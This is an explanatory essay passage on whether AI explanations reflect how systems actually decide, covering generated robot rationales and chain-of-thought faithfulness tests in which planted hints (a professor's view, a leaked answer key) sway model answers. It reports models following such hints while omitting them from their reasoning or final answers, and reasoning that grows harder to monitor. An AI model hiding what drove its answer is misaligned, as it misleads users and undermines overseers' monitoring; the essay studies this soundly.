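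By the same calculation, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that people would make more correct judgments with sources than with explanations if the system is right less than about 75% of the time. Above that, explanations would do better, because they raised agreement with right answers more than sources did. In both studies, the format that looks best for catching errors doesn't produce the most correct judgments when the system is reliable.

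These projections assume that people wouldn't change their behaviour, but they probably would. Someone who uses a system that is right 95% of the time will usually come to accept most of what it produces, with or without reasons. She would then judge more outputs correctly than she would with any of the explanations, but she would miss nearly all of the errors. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether a reason, a source or a case against the answer would still make them check when one of those rare errors came up.

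## Does the stated reason match how the system decided?

A reason can help people judge an output without describing how the system produced it. In Palod and colleagues' study of exam answers, for example, one model wrote the justifications for another model's answers. But explorers who wonder why a robot has stopped presumably want to know what made it stop. A reason's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the output, and its plausibility is how convincing readers find it.

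The robot among the boulders stood still because standing still had the highest learned value of its five possible actions. A faithful reason would be that this value was 2.07 and the next highest was 1.33. The sentence about waiting for a break between the boulders came from a separate model, which Ehsan and colleagues trained to describe moves in human-sounding language.

The sentence may still be partly faithful. The robot learned its values by trial and error, so moving towards a boulder probably has a low value because earlier attempts ended badly. In that sense, the boulders did keep the robot where it was. But waiting for a break requires planning ahead, and the robot only ever chose its next move. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistically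 strict.

### How the robot got its sentences

The method behind the sentences is rationale generation. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues introduced it in *Rationalization* (2017), which already contains the message about the boulders, and Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues developed it further in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019). Both papers use Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. The boulder field is essentially the same game with new artwork. The 2019 version of the method works as follows:

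1. Sixty people played the game online. After each move it paused for ten seconds while the player explained the move aloud, and speech-recognition software transcribed the explanation.
2. The researchers paired each explanation with the move and the state of the game. Players could watch a replay and correct the text. This produced more than 2,000 examples.
3. The researchers trained a neural network of a kind that usually translates between languages. Its input was a string of symbols recording the board, the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives. It learned to output the words a player had used.
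4. Given a new situation and move, the network generates a sentence, such as "I had to move back so that I do not fall off."

None of these steps uses the learned values. The network learns what a person might have said after making the same move, regardless of why the software chose it. In the 2017 version, the input even included the board after the move, which the software couldn't have used when it chose.

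Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the stated reason may not match how the system decided. They defend the method by comparing it with human behaviour. People often don't fully know why they acted, so they come up with a plausible reason when asked, and listeners still learn something from it. The comparison is limited, because someone who says she is waiting for a gap has more or less committed herself to moving when one opens, whereas the robot's sentence has no effect on its next move. Ehsan and colleagues recommend adding other kinds of explanation when users need a more accurate account.

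### What people thought the sentences showed

The first test of the method measured accuracy by how often the network's sentences matched what a typical player would say. From 225 explanations by 12 players, the researchers wrote rules that produced such a sentence for every situation in the game, then compared the network's sentences with them in situations it hadn't seen. The sentences matched 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common kind of sentence. This shows that the network could imitate the players' explanations, but not that its sentences described how the software chose its moves.

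In the 2017 user study, 53 people ranked the three robots by how satisfied they were with what each one told them. They ranked reasons above action statements (p = .006) and action statements above numbers (p < .001). The most common argument for the reason-giving robot was that it explained itself, and one participant felt able to get into its mind.

The 2019 paper reports two more studies. In the first, 128 people rated how far each sentence inspired confidence, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's sentences scored well above sentences picked at random from the players' explanations, but below the best human ones. All of these ratings depend on plausibility. Some participants judged understandability by asking themselves, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?"

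The second study compared two versions of the network. One received only the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog, which was all the game-playing software needed to play well. The other received the whole board and wrote longer sentences with more about future moves. If the software plays from the smaller view, the whole-board version can cite a log outside that view, which played no part in the decision. People still preferred the whole-board version by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, and by 46 to 17 for a companion robot that had just made a mistake.

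One participant wanted the longer sentences to help find and fix the faulty step in the robot's reasoning. But human players chose the frog's moves in these studies, so there was no machine reasoning to fix. Even if software had chosen the moves, correcting the sentence would not have changed the software's learned values.

So none of the three robots gave the explorers an account of its decision that they could both understand and rely on. "I will stand still" was true but gave them little information. The numbers accurately reflected how the robot decided, but hardly anyone could interpret them. The sentence about the boulders was easy to read, and perhaps useful as a description of the field, but it didn't describe how the robot made its decision.

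### Planting a hint

A language model's reasons may not be faithful, even though the same model can write both the answer and the reasons for it. Reasoning models write out their steps, or chain of thought, before they answer, and this text can influence the answer because the model generates the answer from it. A justification written afterwards, like those in Palod and colleagues' study, can't have influenced the answer.

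Researchers can't directly observe everything that leads a language model to an answer, so they test the faithfulness of its explanations indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. One common test dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that biasing features in a prompt could change models' answers without being mentioned in their stated reasoning.

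The test starts with a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask it once as it stands and again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint has probably changed its answer, and the researchers look for an acknowledgement of the hint in the reasoning. The result is a simple share:

*faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer*

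Chen and colleagues applied this test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. According to Young's summary of their results in *Lie to Me* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

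Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, most of them newer, on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. He measured whether the models acknowledged the hints in two ways. First, he had another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Second, he searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to three AI judges.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and three judges |
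|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor, probably because the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as the model's own conclusion. A reader would then know about the professor's opinion without realising how much it had influenced the answer.

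Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% on the first measure, and larger models scored little better than smaller ones. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from 2025. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge counted more responses as acknowledgements, and that the model itself may have changed. These rates are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often a chatbot's reasons are faithful in ordinary use.

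Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. Young's sixth kind of hint added no text and only moved the target answer to the top of the list. Models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance produced as many switches when the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer, that hint changed about 464 answers, not 650, and the reasoning acknowledged it about half the time instead of 35.5%. This correction is probably too large, because the answer's new position may have caused some of the 186 switches.

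A more basic objection, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), is that any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful according to other tests. Giving the models more computation made them mention hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing hint doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful, not that all stated reasoning is faithful.

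For an end user, an incomplete reason can be as misleading as a false one. A chatbot might truthfully say that it recommended a treatment because of a patient's symptoms, but omit that it would have recommended something else if she were a man. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) looked for such omissions without planting hints. The method uses a second model to change one detail of a question at a time, such as a piece of medical evidence, and measures how much each change affects the answer. It then compares the details that mattered with those the explanation implied had mattered. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and others were misleading about which medical evidence had influenced the model.

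Another test asks a model paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. If the model says yes both times, with a sensible argument each time, at least one argument must be wrong, and something other than the arguments may be producing the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. Reasoning models did better than other models but weren't entirely faithful.

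OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so newer models may not be easier to check.

### What reaches the user

Most tests of faithfulness examine text that end users never see. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that developers who connect their products to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models receive a short summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Users of commercial assistants also mostly see a summary, if they see any reasoning at all. The summary may leave out an influence on the answer even if the full reasoning mentions it.

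A model's final answer often doesn't mention a hint that the model followed. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 responses that had followed a misleading hint and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to it. In 55.4% of the responses, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Another 32.4% had them in both places, and 11.8% had them in neither. Someone who read only the answer would have found a sign of the hint about a third of the time.

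The models differed greatly. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained the words, although 93% of its reasoning texts did. The models mentioned the professor in their answers more often than the leaked answer key, which usually appeared only in their reasoning.

This gap probably exaggerates how much the models conceal. Young told them to select one answer and doesn't describe asking for reasons, so many answers may have been short. The reasoning typically ran to thousands of words or word fragments, so common search words such as "source" and "consistent" were more likely to appear in it by chance. A fairer test for end users would be to ask the model to justify its answer and then check whether the justification mentions the hint.

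Showing users the full reasoning might not help much either, because a step that looks important to a reader may have had little effect on the model. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in a reasoning text had influenced later ones. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time.

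### Whether users notice an unfaithful reason

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant's help. The assistant replied in 11 styles. Some gave no reason, some gave an ordinary reason, and some gave a reason the researchers had instructed the model to make false.

Reply style did not significantly affect participants' trust in the assistant when they rated replies one at a time (p = .60). But when they ranked replies side by side, they trusted those with deliberately false reasons less than those with ordinary reasons. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may spot misleading replies when they can compare them but are poor at doing so otherwise. Chatbot users normally get a single reply to a question, so they usually can't make this comparison.

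The side-by-side result may not show that people can detect unfaithful reasons. Participants couldn't see how the model had chosen a headline, so they could judge only whether the reason fitted the headline. A model that has to invent a false reason may well write an odd one, and people could have ranked it low for that. A plausible false reason wouldn't have given them this clue. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the ordinary reasons were faithful, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure this.

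People can easily mistake a plausible reason for one that matches how the system decided. Most participants in Palod and colleagues' study did this with justifications that came from a different model.

### Two views of what a reason is for

Some researchers hold that an unfaithful reason doesn't provide transparency. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's stated reasoning isn't enough to understand the model without separate evidence that the reasoning is faithful, though it is still useful for communication and monitoring. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for user-friendly explanations may be making them more plausible and less faithful. A doctor who reads a sensible medical reason has no cause to look for bias behind it, so she may be worse off than with a recommendation alone.

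The opposing view is that a faithful reason may not help end users, who usually want to know whether an output is right. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that reasoning can reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect. If a shopping assistant calculates a total from last year's ticket prices and lists them, its reason is faithful but the total is wrong. Conversely, a route drawn through a maze shows the way out whether or not the system used that route to find its answer. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations are not presented as the model's own reasoning, but they seemed to help people judge its answers.

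Which view is right for a user depends largely on whether she can check the argument. A parent who looks up the ticket prices and redoes the sum doesn't need to know how the assistant arrived at the total. A patient who can't assess a medical argument has to treat it as a sign that the system had good grounds, so it matters whether the argument gives its actual grounds. She can learn almost nothing from the fact that the system produced an argument afterward, because a language model can write one for a wrong answer too. If she learned that the answer rested on a remark about what some professor believes, she would have good reason to doubt it.

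After-the-fact arguments therefore suit people who want to check a single answer or learn about a subject. People need faithful reasons to find a fault in the system, predict what it will do in the next case, discover whether it treats people unfairly, or contest a decision such as a refused loan.

Baker and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, argue that a model's reasoning can be very informative for monitoring even when it doesn't fully match the model's computation. For example, a reviewer learns something important if the reasoning mentions a leaked answer key, though she can't conclude that the model ignored the key if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

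Designers could reduce the confusion by using "I chose this answer because" only for reasons that describe how the system decided, and "Here is an argument for this answer" for other justifications. The robot could also display "I will stand still. No gap between the boulders is wide enough." The explorers could check both sentences against the video, and neither sentence describes how the robot decided.
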